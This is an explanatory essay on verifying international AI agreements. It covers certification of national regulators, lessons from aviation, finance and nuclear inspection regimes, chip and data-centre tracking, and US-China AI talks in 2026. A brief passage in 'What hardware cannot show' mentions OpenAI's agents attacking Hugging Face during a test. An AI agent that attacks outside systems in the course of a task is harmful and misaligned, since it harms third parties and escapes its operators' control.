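*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether a country's laws meet a shared minimum standard and whether its regulator can enforce them. National regulators would still deal with companies, although a small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly. The proposal does not cover military and intelligence systems.

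One possible standard would require each country to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for the chips they buy and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these bans into its law. That would help with a common weakness of international agreements, where each government would rather let another one face the political consequences of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement could unravel if one or two large markets left it.

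A 2022 review of international treaties found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did better. But the trade penalty would be hard to apply to its likely first target, the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and would probably fail the assessment because it has no federal licensing law for frontier models. Other countries would then have to ban goods made with American AI, which by now would include much of the world's software. Few governments would do that, and the US government knows it. The threat is more believable against a small country that tries to attract developers with lax rules.

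*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency check each country's rules, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Customs officers can stop chips more easily than software, and the supply is concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Import limits still wouldn't put much pressure on the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could in principle refuse to supply it, both rely on American military protection.

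Any such body would also have to agree on its standards quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that international standard setting tends to be slow and suggests working with faster expert groups. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players and letting others join later.

Researchers have begun to grade governments. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether a country has joined AI investigations with other countries or issued decisions against foreign AI providers. A low grade has no consequences, but in three other fields a bad assessment can do a country serious harm.

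| | Aviation | Finance | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency; the United States also issues its own ratings | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| What they inspect | A government's oversight of its airlines, airports and aircraft | Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and how well authorities apply them | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it |
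| What triggers escalation | A serious failure of oversight | Serious weaknesses that a country does not fix in time | A finding by the IAEA's board that a country broke its safeguards agreement |
| Who imposes the cost | Other countries' aviation authorities | Banks and investors, and governments in the worst cases | The UN Security Council, or countries acting on their own |

### Aviation

ICAO publishes how well each country meets its standards, but it can't ground an airline, so other governments do. The FAA rates countries against the ICAO standards and can keep a failing country's airlines out of the United States. In practice, airlines that already fly there can usually continue, but they cannot add routes until their government improves.

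In 2015 ICAO flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. Mexico lost its top FAA rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. In both cases the airlines lost business because of their governments' failures, which gave them a reason to lobby for better oversight.

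These penalties work partly because they do little harm to the country imposing them. American passengers hardly notice if a Thai airline can't open a new route, but cutting off a leading AI model would immediately hurt its users.

The system is also much weaker against a powerful country. The FAA had lost track of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, but no government gave the United States a failing grade for it. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other governments acted against the aircraft instead. China grounded it the next day, the EU the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. Governments could likewise ban one dangerous AI model, which would be far more realistic than banning everything made with American AI.

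### Finance

The FATF sends assessors from other countries to examine a country's laws and, separately, to judge how well the system works against 11 outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and North Korea and Iran have been on it for years.

Banks become more cautious about customers from a listed country, and investors may leave. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than other countries.

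Getting countries to apply their new laws has been harder. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively against financial crime. An AI body would probably have the same problem. A government could copy California's SB 53 in a few weeks and pass an assessment that looked only at its laws. Assessors should therefore check what the regulator does, such as how many models it has tested, how often it has demanded changes and whether developers made them.

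The FATF, too, has been more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put the country on one of its lists. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist Russia, although Ukraine had asked it to.

### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors visit sites and compare these declarations with what they find, using cameras, seals and samples. If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council.

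At first, IAEA inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared. This let Iraq run a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

Nuclear inspectors have often been better at detecting violations than governments have been at responding to them. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council the next year, but the Council imposed no sanctions at the time. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran's case reached the Council in 2006 and led to sanctions, then to a 2015 deal with unusually close inspections, which the United States abandoned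 in 2018. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspections are part of the reason, although American promises to defend allies probably mattered at least as much.

The nuclear model fits AI badly in one respect, because the United States and China would be the two most important countries to inspect and both can veto any action by the Security Council. The nuclear treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, the same five countries that hold vetoes, to accept full inspections. Those five could agree on inspecting everyone else because they all wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI, and they leave open whether the new organisation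 should belong to the UN.

### What chips and buildings can show

Iraq's secret programme shows why inspectors need evidence that the government did not supply. For AI, the best source is probably hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine crucial to chip production. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly every new AI chip before anyone could hide it.

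Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

A chip's response time can also help to prove where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. The method is less invasive than an inspection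 visit, but it works only if inspectors already know about the chip and it replies.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. They warn that the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a government trying hard to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

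A site of 10,000 chips could still do a lot of training. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and if training achieves 40% of that, the whole site manages about 4 × 10¹⁸. The time it needs to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in 29 days. The largest developers use far more chips than this, so a rival to their newest models would be hard to hide today. But better training methods keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, so dangerous training will gradually fit into sites that nobody can see.

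At a site they know about, inspectors could also check what the operator says it ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of the training from one saved copy of the model and check that the result matches the next saved copy.

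*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that treaty inspectors and domestic regulators have quite different needs. A domestic regulator can order a company to install a monitoring device, but under a treaty, two rival governments would each have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

### What hardware cannot show

A complete register of chips would have shown nothing unusual about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were running on computers the company was entitled to use, in a test it had chosen to run. The problem was the models' behavior, and studying that requires testing the models or reading their logs.

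Observers can learn little from hardware about what it is being used for. The same chips can help design a medicine or a toxin, and they use about as much electricity for both. Running a finished model also takes much less computing power than training one, so a thief who copied a model's weights could use it at a site too small for satellites to detect.

Verifying a limit on research would be harder still, since a new training method may begin as an idea tested on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on catching evaders could also show them how to evade.

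So hardware checks could show that a government had missed or was hiding a large data centre, but not whether its regulator had properly tested the models in the data centres it knew about. The international body would have to check the regulator's work, for example by repeating a random sample of its tests, much as technicians remeasured factory emissions in Gujarat. It would need access to the models to do this, and the government could refuse.

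### The United States and China in late 2026

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that official contact on AI safety then stopped for two years. The two presidents agreed to restart it during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first meeting had taken place by 24 September, and Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

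Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the most concrete result so far. The governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

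Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

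The two governments can verify almost none of this. Either one can test whether someone answers the incident channel, but it can't tell whether the other side is reporting all its incidents. The military understanding is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to watch the other country's command systems in use. Even then, the understanding might permit an officer to approve a machine's decisions after a few seconds' thought.

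The incident channel could be useful anyway. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, especially if the company's logs supported it. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) similarly argue that the two countries have plenty to discuss even though neither is ready to slow down.

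### Whether powerful countries would accept inspectors

Many people doubt that either country would let foreigners examine its most valuable technology. American officials would worry that inspectors might steal model weights or training methods. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. On the Chinese side, Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Belfield's plan would do little to calm that fear, since it builds on the export controls that already keep advanced chips from China. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

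They reply that rivals have inspected each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while their counterparts did the same in Magna, Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but had no right to go through the factory studying designs. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

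The treaty's gate inspections for missiles show that inspectors can check a limit without learning everything about the technology. Hashed traffic records and power meters outside a data centre could allow similar checks for AI. Trager and colleagues propose that each country's own regulator deal with its companies, which would expose less information but require other countries to trust that regulator more.

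But the precedent is weaker than it looks. Missiles are easy to count, and the treaty banned a whole class of them, so any that inspectors found was a violation. Both governments had also decided they could do without these weapons, while neither seems ready to do without frontier AI. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

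A legal right to inspect isn't enough if governments are afraid to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but in the treaty's first 28 years none did, despite several accusations of cheating.

The United States and China could start by exchanging lists of their data centres above 10 megawatts and allowing a few visits a year to confirm what is there. This would reveal very little, since satellites can find most of these sites anyway and neither country would have to show the other a model. Both would learn whether the equipment works and whether the other side admits inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes a similar case for using chip export checks to test methods that a later AI agreement might need.
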